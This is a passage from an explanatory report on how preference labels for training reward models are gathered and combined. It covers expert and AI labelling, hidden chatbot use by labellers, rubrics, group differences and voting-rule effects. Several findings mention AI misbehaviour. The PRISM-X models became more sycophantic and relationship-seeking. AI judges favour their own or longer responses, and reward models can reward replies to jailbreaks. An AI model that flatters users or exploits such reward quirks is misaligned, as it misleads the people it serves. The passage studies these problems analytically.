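| HelpSteer3: general, STEM and code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3: multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3: general only | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| HelpSteer3: STEM only | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3: code only | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Skywork's 2024 collection | 73.6% | 64.9% |

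With the same base model, the best HelpSteer3 results are about five points above HelpSteer2's. Wang and colleagues report a larger gain of about 10 points over the best published reward models, which had scored 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. But those models started from different base models, so the five-point gain is the fairer estimate of what the new data added.

Even an expert's label is useful for finding errors only if the instructions give errors enough weight. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the reward model trained only on the software engineers' labels scored 54.8%, while the one trained only on STEM labels scored 66.7%. NVIDIA had asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark tests only correctness.

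NVIDIA's team also trained a language model against these reward models. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model trained on general, STEM and code data, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one, which had done better on RM-Bench. With an older NVIDIA reward model, it reached 80.7. The reward model that produced the highest score was more sensitive to response length, and an AI judge scored the responses, so some of the gain may come from style.

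None of these results isolates expertise, because the specialists and the general labellers judged different prompts.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined a small amount of human labelling with a great deal of AI labelling. They started from 40 million public comparisons, most involving machine-written text, and processed them in two stages. The first stage, which they repeated eight times, produced about a million pairs:

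1. Language models described each pair, recording the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it.
2. People checked a seed set of pairs, using those descriptions and a strict protocol. Their verified labels became the "gold" data.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on "silver" pairs, which language models had labelled, and tested it on the gold ones.
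4. They searched the unchecked pairs for ones similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong prediction brought in eight similar pairs. If the model gave the right choice a probability p above 50%, it brought in 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so four at 60% and one at 95%.
5. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and the researchers combined their votes.

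The second stage involved no people. A pair kept its existing label if the best reward model so far agreed with it. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified labels. Another filter kept pairs whose original label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the best reward model. In the end, the researchers kept 26 million pairs.

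Their best reward model trained on these pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model has 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%. Filtering mattered more than volume. In an earlier version of the project, 12 million unfiltered pairs added almost nothing, while about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the previous record. The reward model also helped in training. A small Llama model averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after imitation training, 34.4 after reinforcement learning with the best earlier Skywork reward model, and 40.9 with the new one.

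Liu and colleagues also tested how much help the labellers needed. The same people labelled three similar batches of comparisons with different resources:

| What the labellers had | Reward model's average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model, before the new labels | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also the AI-written descriptions | 72.1 | +1.1 |
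| Also search engines, strong AI models and the full protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The gain is 3.2 points over the seed model and 2.8 over labellers who had no help. The human labels didn't produce all of the gain, because the rest of the pipeline, including AI labelling, stayed in place. In a separate breakdown, human curation added 2.3 points to the seed model's score, and showing the language models similar gold examples added the other 0.9. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1.

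Before the test, reward models trained on the three batches already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but a difference of 2.8 points probably isn't. When Arena's organisers had graduate students recheck visitors' votes, they couldn't separate the effect of expertise from that of the extra time and the search engine. Here the labellers were the same throughout, so the result is good evidence that checking helps whatever the labeller's expertise. It doesn't show how much search and AI each contributed. Labellers had to look up factual claims and have a language model run code, but they were not allowed to let the model decide.

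### AI feedback against human labels

Language models can label more accurately than crowd workers on some simple tasks. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and crowd workers classify tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. However, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found that models fell short of human experts on five data sets from three specialist fields, and that reasoning models were rarely significantly better than the others.

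How accurately AI models label depends heavily on the subject. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 59.8% of JudgeBench's comparisons right, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, got 86.2% at its highest setting. o3-mini was right on all of the coding comparisons but only 67.5% of those testing knowledge. This fits the team's experience that language models were faster and more reliable than its human labellers at mathematics and code. Today's models are stronger than any in these 2025 tests, so the results probably understate how well AI can now label.

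*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) still found a gap between medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro when both graded the same open answers. Their agreement was 0.649, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A senior physician who reviewed 74 disagreements found that the human graders focused on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically. AI judges relied more on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors of context, so they could make the same mistake as a lay reader who trusts an answer because it looks right.

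Liu and colleagues had several kinds of labeller relabel their gold pairs and measured agreement with the original human labels:

| Labellers | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

People and models did best together, but the test favoured that result because people using AI tools had made the gold labels and the examples shown to the models came from the gold set. Unaided people beat unaided models by 13 points on subjective comparisons, where a model can't simply look up the answer, and that result is harder to explain away.

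The same team trained a reward model on each of the popular public data sets. The model trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, averaged 68.8% across the benchmarks, compared with 68.2% for HelpSteer3 and 63.6% for HelpSteer2. The model trained on a set of Arena votes averaged only 61.7% but was the best at predicting other Arena votes, with 69.4%. These scores show that good AI labels can be about as useful for training as expensive human ones. But the data sets differ in size and prompts, and most of the benchmarks' own labels came from automatic methods, so the comparison doesn't establish that GPT-4 labels better than NVIDIA's contractors.

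An AI labeller's biases carry over into the data. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. The order of the responses can also sway a judge. In HelpSteer2, people preferred the second response only about 5 percentage points more often than the first, whereas earlier research had found position biases of 25% to 75% in GPT-4 and Claude judges. Developers can cancel position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, but this doesn't remove a preference for a familiar style.

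A second AI judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) rebuilt its legal comparisons with labels from other AI judges, and 91.7% of pairs kept the same winner while only 1.2% reversed. The data therefore depended little on the choice of judge, but all the judges could still share a misreading that a lawyer would catch.

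Cost is the clearest advantage of AI feedback:

| Labeller | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT in 2023, classifying a short text | Under $0.003 a label |
| Language model guided by human labels | $0.05 a comparison (Liu and colleagues' planning assumption) |
| Crowd worker in 2023 | $0.25 a comparison |
| Skywork's trained labellers | $0.10–0.70 a comparison |
| Practising lawyer | $4–32 a comparison |

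The crowd price comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which allowed a minute per comparison at $15 an hour. The lawyers' figures use the median time of just under two minutes in *JudgmentBench* and its valuations of lawyers' time at $125 and $1,000 an hour. Skywork's figure may be low because some of the researchers labelled without pay.

### Sending the hard cases to people

A developer can have a language model label every comparison and pay experts to label only the difficult ones. If an AI label costs $0.05 and a lawyer's costs $4, having lawyers label 100,000 comparisons costs $400,000. Having AI label all of them and lawyers also label the most difficult 10% costs $45,000.

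Disagreement between several language models seems to identify the difficult cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, experts agreed with each other 93% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. So the method finds hard cases, but one expert's answer may not be enough to decide them. Having three lawyers label each one would raise the bill in the example to $125,000, still less than a third of the cost of having one lawyer label everything. The method also misses any case where all the models make the same mistake, so the developer should send experts a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

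Experts can give reasons as well as labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), language models labelled thousands of tutoring transcripts by following a written codebook. The models matched expert labels 64.9% of the time when experts labelled the disputed cases and gave their reasons, compared with 57.8% when the models used a codebook that experts had revised. Reasons probably help because a model can apply them to similar cases, whereas a label alone settles only one. Even with the reasons, more than a third of the models' labels differed from the experts'.

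### Labellers who use chatbots

Comparing human labels with AI labels assumes that the human labellers didn't use AI themselves. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

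In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 of whom had seen signs of AI use. They also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site, admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 people who answered their own survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

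These studies cover writing, and none measured how often people ask a chatbot which response to prefer. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's contractors, some of whom rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught. Cox gives no overall rate. Reviewers look for repetitive words, typical punctuation and very fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which are described as unreliable in their instructions.

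Labellers who use a chatbot are harder to detect when they rank responses than when they write them, because a ranking has no writing style to examine. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, while a chatbot chooses the long one 80% of the time. If a third of labellers copy the chatbot, the short answer's share falls to 47%, and the data wrongly show that most people prefer the long one. Copied choices can also agree with one another, so the contaminated data may look better on the usual checks of agreement between labellers. Asking for written reasons, as NVIDIA did, gives reviewers something to inspect, though a chatbot can write those too.

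A ban on AI tools therefore doesn't guarantee that labels are free of AI influence. Using AI doesn't necessarily make labels worse. Skywork's labellers did best with it, but they used it openly and made the final decision. When labellers hide their use of AI, the developer may pay human prices for AI feedback without knowing whose biases it contains. Another contractor told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst.

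### Expert rubrics and AI graders

Experts who are too expensive to judge every response can write rubrics for an AI grader instead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that rubrics are better than a single reward score because they assess each quality separately. It also cites a proof that over-optimisation begins among the highest-scoring responses, where reward models are poor at distinguishing excellent responses from good ones.

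*JudgmentBench* tested pairwise comparison against rubric scoring. Its researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers then either compared pairs of answers or scored answers against rubrics that other lawyers had written. Comparisons favoured the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. All eight AI graders in the study also did better with comparisons.

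One reason is that answers from different quality levels got the same score on about three-quarters of the individual rubric criteria. Lawyers may also recognise good judgement or persuasive writing without being able to list in advance what makes it good.

But the better answers were usually longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker answers to make them longer than the better ones, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the advantage over chance. If the same share applies to the overall result, comparisons would fall to roughly 56%, barely ahead of rubrics. This calculation is rough because a better legal answer may need to be longer, and rubric scores may benefit from length too. Still, the study is weaker evidence for rankings than it appears from its main figures.

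Training results are more favourable to rubrics. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on prompts with an average of seven expert-curated criteria each, and a Gemini model graded its answers. The number of perfect answers on 81 validation prompts rose from 21 to 30, and the answers became a third shorter. The average training score peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three models on AI-written rubrics for 2,000 user queries. All three improved on two general benchmarks, although an AI judge also scored those.

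The rubric has to fit the question. In tests on research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* found that general rubrics written by people predicted human preferences barely better than chance. Rubrics from models trained to write one for each question predicted them about 61% of the time when an AI judge supplied the training reward, and about 65% when human comparisons did. Human comparisons were still needed to teach the model what to put in a rubric.

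*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that AI-written rubrics can leave out needed criteria, include several that measure the same thing, or reward the worse response. If three criteria all reward detail, for example, a model can get triple credit for adding it. The researchers split broad criteria into narrower ones, removed the faulty ones and gave less weight to those that overlapped. Training then raised the reward by up to 160% for one small model, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. Part of that increase is just a higher score on the rubrics themselves, but scores also rose on separate tests, including one on health.

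*JudgmentBench* also cites studies in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference reward models, and did better in medicine and science than models graded with a single overall score. In such tasks, experts can often say in advance what a good answer must contain. Rankings remain more useful where quality is hard to spell out, as in persuasive writing, or where a developer doesn't yet know which criteria matter. None of these studies compared a model trained on experts' rankings with one trained on the same experts' rubrics. The *JudgmentBench* data would allow a small version of that experiment, but the paper leaves it to future work.

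## Whose preferences does the model learn?

Expertise and fact-checking can help labellers catch errors in a response, but they can't settle how blunt a chatbot should be, whether a joke is offensive, or whether a model should take a side on abortion. Careful people disagree about these questions, so what a model learns depends on which people the developer asked and how it combined their choices.

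### OpenAI's test on new labellers

Labellers who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data also preferred it to GPT-3, but GPT-3 was a weak baseline. Ouyang and colleagues ran a harder test of whether a reward model trained on some labellers' preferences can predict those of others. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose data was used in training.

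A drop of 2.8 points suggests that the reward models had mostly learned what the labellers had in common. The labellers were alike in many ways: all five groups had apparently passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and used the same chat room. Most of them were English speakers, and over 96% of the data was in English. The small drop is good evidence that one set of contractors can stand in for another recruited in much the same way, but weak evidence about people whom OpenAI would never have recruited.

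Ouyang and colleagues also point out that customers influenced the model through their prompts. For most of the project those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees.

### Models trained on different groups

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different responses.

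The prompts were all about gender and came from safety and bias benchmarks. A small model with no safety filtering wrote the responses. The researchers told it to answer some prompts as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so that the responses would reflect different values.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups being compared. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

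| Groups | Difference in ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower | Women's model was 3.5 points less toxic |
| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher | Liberals' model scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness |
| Black and white participants | Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher | White participants' model scored 4.6 points higher for emotional awareness |

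The differences in ratings are smaller than they look, because they are differences in odds. If half of women called a response toxic and men's odds of doing so were 18% lower, about 45% of men would call it toxic. Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

The differences between the trained models were also small on a 100-point scale, but they were consistent across the seven base models and appeared only in the quality that the labellers had rated. For example, a model trained on women's toxicity ratings was no more emotionally aware than one trained on men's.

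In each comparison between groups, the model trained on ratings from the group that judged the original responses more harshly scored better. Harshness alone shouldn't have this effect, because DPO uses only which of two responses people rated higher, and that order stays the same if one group marks everything a point lower. The groups must have ranked some responses differently, or used the scale differently enough to change which pairs were available for training.

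The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. If it rates emotional awareness more like the typical white or liberal participant does, models trained on those groups' preferences will score higher even if every group would prefer its own model. To check this, the researchers would have had to ask each group to judge the finished models.

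People within the same group also disagreed a great deal. Chance-corrected agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement is presumably random error, but a developer who trains a model on "women's preferences" is still averaging over women who disagree.

### Rating scales and majority votes

Ali and colleagues found larger differences when they kept the participants the same and changed how they processed the toxicity ratings:

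| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 24.2 |
| Average rating of each response | 22.9 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | 22.5 |
| Every rating, reduced to two points, without neutral ratings | 19.8 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| First person's rating only | 14.6 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

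Using a five-point rating scale instead of a two-point one improved the result by 4.4 points, slightly more than the gap between the men's and women's models. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote improved it by 8.4 points, or 53%. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which a majority vote discards.

The table supports that conclusion only in part. Keeping every rating gives about three times as much data as keeping one per response, which could have helped by itself. But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it did almost as well as keeping them all, so the amount of data can't fully explain the differences in results.

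The five-point scale also put majority voting at a disadvantage in this study, because three people often give three different ratings. The researchers broke such ties at random, which may be why a majority vote did little better than one person's rating. Unanimous ratings probably did poorly because people disagreed on 85% of the responses, which left too little data. Majority voting might be at less of a disadvantage when people simply choose between two responses.

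The training method made an even bigger difference. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 2.0 points.

In this experiment, the choice of group mattered less than how the researchers handled the ratings. That might not hold for other subjects or a wider range of countries. Only about a fifth of the participants were conservative, and prompts about gender may divide men and women more than most requests do, or Germans and Americans less.

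### A more varied pool

The PRISM project recruited far more widely. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes how 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The participants rated the responses and described their backgrounds and values. They included about 300 people from the United States and 300 from the United Kingdom, with each sample matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. But all the participants were English-speaking Prolific workers, and the whole group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

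The models' ranking varied by region. One Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

The researchers also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew a panel from the American or British sample, let it pick its favourite model, and checked how much other people in that sample liked the choice. Smaller panels were more likely to make a poor choice. In the American sample, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people did at least as well as mixed panels for the sample as a whole but worse for people who weren't white, which a developer would miss by looking only at the average satisfaction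 of all users.

In the American sample, even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. If participants had chosen at random, each model would have won 25% of the time. Differences in taste partly explain why no model won more often, but so do luck and inconsistency, since the models sometimes gave a weak answer and people sometimes chose carelessly.

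PRISM chose among existing models and trained none. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues used its ratings to train models and invited 530 of the participants back two years later to judge them. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a version that also learned a small set of numbers representing each person's tastes
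- a Llama model that received a written description of the person instead.

People preferred both of the models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two. The personalised version did only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's ratings. This could mean that people mostly wanted the same things. Alternatively, an average of about 46 ratings per person may have been too few to learn individual tastes, or tastes may have changed in two years.

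The result also doesn't show that a varied labeller pool makes a better model, because none of the four models had learned from an equally large but narrower pool. Training on PRISM ratings made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, and a broader pool doesn't protect against a bias that nearly everyone in it shares. Kirk and colleagues worry about the traits' long-term effects.

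A language model isn't yet a good substitute for such a pool. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate each participant from that person's profile. It ranked the four models in roughly the right order overall, but it predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones.

### What one reward model does with divided opinion

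Most developers put everyone's choices into one reward model, which has to give each response a single score. Suppose 55% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
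| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. Yet the Bradley-Terry formula gives B the highest score, because B wins every comparison with C. The fitted scores imply that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. If labellers compare only A and B, A's score is 0.20 higher than B's.

The column of averages is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival it beats on each ballot. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on the pooled choices of people who disagree ranks responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

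Real data rarely meet those conditions, so the winner can depend on which comparisons the developer collects. In the example, A overtakes B only if labellers compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they make each of the other two comparisons. This could happen unintentionally. If the model being trained stops writing responses like C, later batches of on-policy data will contain mostly A and B, and the reward model will start to favour A.

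B is a reasonable compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 45% of people rank A last. But most developers never decided to look for a compromise. They chose a formula for fitting scores, and that formula also acts as a voting rule.

The rule also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so they choose responses that don't mention the grants. The chatbot learns to leave them out. Low-income students may then lose their way of paying for college, even though reading about the grants would take the other users only a few seconds.

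Siththaranjan and colleagues also conclude from voting theory that labellers can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. In the three-response example, the people who like A best could falsely rank C above B. If slightly more than 35% of all labellers did so, B's average would fall below 55% and A would win. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to try this, but volunteers with a cause might, especially if they could coordinate.

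Reinforcement learning can then turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. If labellers compare only A and B, 55% prefer A, and the starting model is equally likely to write either one, ideal training with a drift penalty of β = 1 would produce A 55% of the time, matching the vote. At β = 0.1 it would produce A 88% of the time, and at β = 0.05, 98%. Users would then rarely see B, although 45% of labellers preferred it.

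### Ways to represent disagreement

A developer needs to know whether labellers' preferences really differ before choosing a method to handle the differences. If two groups gave different ratings because they understood "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues advise fixing the question instead of building a separate model for each group. Labellers who rate inconsistently can also make a group look more divided than it is.

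One option is to train a separate model for each group. Ouyang and colleagues suggested something similar, a model that could take on the preferences of whichever group was using it. Separate models would each learn from less data. Splitting 60,000 comparisons evenly between four groups would leave 15,000 each, which on the trend in OpenAI's summarisation project would lower a reward model's accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points. Training them separately would help only if the groups' preferences differed enough to outweigh that loss.

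Training a separate model for each type of labeller also takes more computation. *BA-DPO* (2026) compares several ways of handling labellers' biases, including EM-DPO, which uses this approach. With three types of labeller and four rounds of training, EM-DPO took five times as many steps as any other method, and the researchers ran it only on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The developer must also decide which model each user gets. A model can also affect people outside the group it serves, for example by writing propaganda for users who want it.

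The personalised model in *PRISM-X* applies the same idea but takes fewer resources, because all users share one network and only the small set of numbers differs between them. But it needs ratings from each user, and the gain in that study was slight.

Developers can also have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that labellers disagreed or applied different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without being given this information. Penalising responses with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

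However, the range doesn't show who disagreed or why, and the developer still needs a rule for turning it into a decision. The cautious rule that worked against jailbreaks could do harm elsewhere. For example, labellers would also disagree about including information on Pell Grants, so a penalty for disagreement might remove it.

A third approach keeps one model but gives some people's choices more weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggest doing this for labellers from a minority group when a response particularly affects that group. Other researchers have designed training that gives priority to whichever group the model currently serves worst. In a system called jury learning, the developer models each labeller separately, then picks a "jury" by specifying each group's share of it.

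Weighting labels by group makes the data noisier. If a group supplies 10% of the labels and the developer gives it half the influence, each of its labels counts nine times as much as anyone else's. A thousand labels weighted this way are about as precise as 360 equally weighted ones. The developer also has to defend its choice of weights and record labellers' backgrounds, which raises privacy problems.

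None of these methods can recover a preference that labellers had no chance to express. Ali and colleagues cite the Community Alignment data set, whose creators found that 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than people in five countries did.

### Three roles for labellers

Choosing among these methods requires some idea of what the labellers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles. Labellers may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, so that their decision counts whether or not the designers agree with it.

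Each role calls for a different pool and a different test of quality:

| Role | Who should label | Typical question | Test of quality | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' labels | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between labellers | A single verdict is usually enough |
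| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | How well the sample represents the community | Keep the share of votes on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be allowed to write this? | Whether the selection and procedure were fair | Majority rule is a starting point, but needs a moral argument |

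High agreement between labellers is a good sign in the first two rows but means little in the other two. If the public is divided, a representative sample should be divided too, and a developer who removes the dissenters makes the sample unrepresentative.

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first row because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and selected labellers who agreed with them. On that view, the test on new labellers was irrelevant, because the aim was for the model to do what the researchers wanted. If OpenAI had wanted evidence of the public's preferences, the test would have been relevant, but its pool of labellers would have been too narrow.

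Coyne reads Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic as closer to the evidence role, since they let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. But both companies mixed the roles. OpenAI also tested whether its labellers could recognise speech that particular groups find offensive, and Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with workers, which made the workers' judgements less independent. Vague instructions cause a similar problem, because a labeller told to make sure that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why labellers agree so little.

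Extending the designers' judgement lets a few employees make decisions that affect millions of people. Coyne calls this a risk of elitism and paternalism. The defence of this approach is that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, and nobody else can be blamed for the result. That seems sufficient for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral.

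Treating labellers' judgements as evidence makes sense only if there is something to get right. Labellers can be wrong about a drug dose or about what their neighbours find offensive, but neither the facts nor a shared standard can settle some political questions. It can also be hard to say who the experts are, because people who have suffered a particular harm may notice it in a response when better-qualified outsiders don't. Coyne therefore recommends a diverse pool of labellers to judge harm, even if it doesn't match the population.

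Coyne considers three objections to giving labellers authority. The first is that "authority" is too grand a word for people clicking on answers. Coyne replies that the word means only that labellers' decisions give the developer a reason to act even when the developer disagrees. The second is that a person asked whether a response is harmful can only give evidence about harm. That is often true, but a question such as "which do you prefer?" has no outside standard, so the answer can be treated as a decision.

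The third objection is that labellers answer to the company that hired them, so they can't have independent power over it. Coyne compares them to an independent agency, which a government creates and then leaves alone. The comparison works only if the company commits in advance to accepting results it dislikes and can't dismiss labellers for disagreeing with its staff. Coyne acknowledges that companies seldom explicitly agree to this. PRISM's census-matched samples come closest to the right selection, but their members had all chosen to join a site for paid surveys, and no developer had promised to follow their decisions.

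A company may also claim public authority for its model by advertising that a representative panel shaped it, when the company chose the panel for agreeing with its staff. The company then appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control. Coyne thinks this is worse than openly following the designers' own judgement.

Even if a panel had real authority to decide for the public, someone would still have to choose the voting rule. In the earlier example, A wins under majority rule and B wins under the Borda count, although both rules treat every labeller equally. The panel would need a say in which rule to use, or at least to know the rule before it voted.

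Coyne proposes dividing the work by subject instead of collecting one overall preference. Designers would decide style, knowledgeable people would check facts, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and a representative panel would decide how the model handles political controversy. Labelling and computing would both cost more. The developer would also have to decide how much each judgement counts when they conflict, for example when much of the community finds an accurate answer offensive. An ordinary reward model already makes that trade-off without anyone having to state it.

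## Which prompts and responses must the comparisons cover?

Under any voting rule, labellers can vote only on the responses they see. Suppose a model could give three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, and labellers compare only A and B. Their choices determine the gap between A's score and B's but contain no direct information about C. The reward model still scores C, as it does any text, but that score is a guess.

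If the reward model wrongly gives a response a high score, training can make that response much more common. Suppose labellers never saw response C, and the reward model scores A at 1, B at 0 and C at 3, although people would have ranked C last. The starting model writes A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. Ideal training with a drift penalty of β = 0.5 would raise C to 49%. If labellers had seen C and the reward model had learned to score it at −2, the trained model would almost never write C and would write A 88% of the time.

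Labellers don't have to see every possible response, because a reward model learns features that many responses share. If labellers preferred one response to another because it was clearer, the reward model may rightly give a high score to a response that is clearer still. But it can also extend a pattern too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a data set in which the longer answer is always better. A reward model trained on it may keep favouring longer answers after extra length stops helping.

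### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Coverage can be expressed as the ratio of how often the trained model gives a response to how often the model that supplied the comparisons gave it. If those figures are 20% and 1%, the ratio is 20. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a limit on how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible one. The limit is proportional to the largest such ratio multiplied by the reward model's typical error on its own data. A reward model that is accurate on its data can therefore still score responses wrongly when the language model has learned to give ones that were rare in that data.

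They also prove that DPO needs comparisons that cover everything any model might write. Narrower coverage is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores have an upper limit. The comparisons then need to cover only what a model might write while staying fairly close to its starting point.

The difference comes from how each method limits drift. Suppose the starting model writes only A and B, and the best possible model would write A 60% of the time and B 40%. With β = 0.1, DPO might set both scores 0.05 too low. The gap between them is still right, so the loss on the comparisons doesn't change. But both probabilities shrink by a factor of 0.61, to 36.4% and 24.3%, and the remaining 39.3% goes to a third response, C, which no labeller has seen. RLHF would sample C during training and apply a huge drift penalty, but DPO doesn't sample responses during training, so it wouldn't penalise C.

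This is a worst case, and the proof assumes that all labellers share the same underlying preferences. To test the idea, Song and colleagues added a drift penalty to DPO, calculated on new, unlabelled responses from the model in training. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, the penalty raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced drift by more than a quarter. A developer can therefore keep a model away from unfamiliar responses without buying more labels, but needs new comparisons to find out whether some of those responses are better.

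### Why comparisons go out of date

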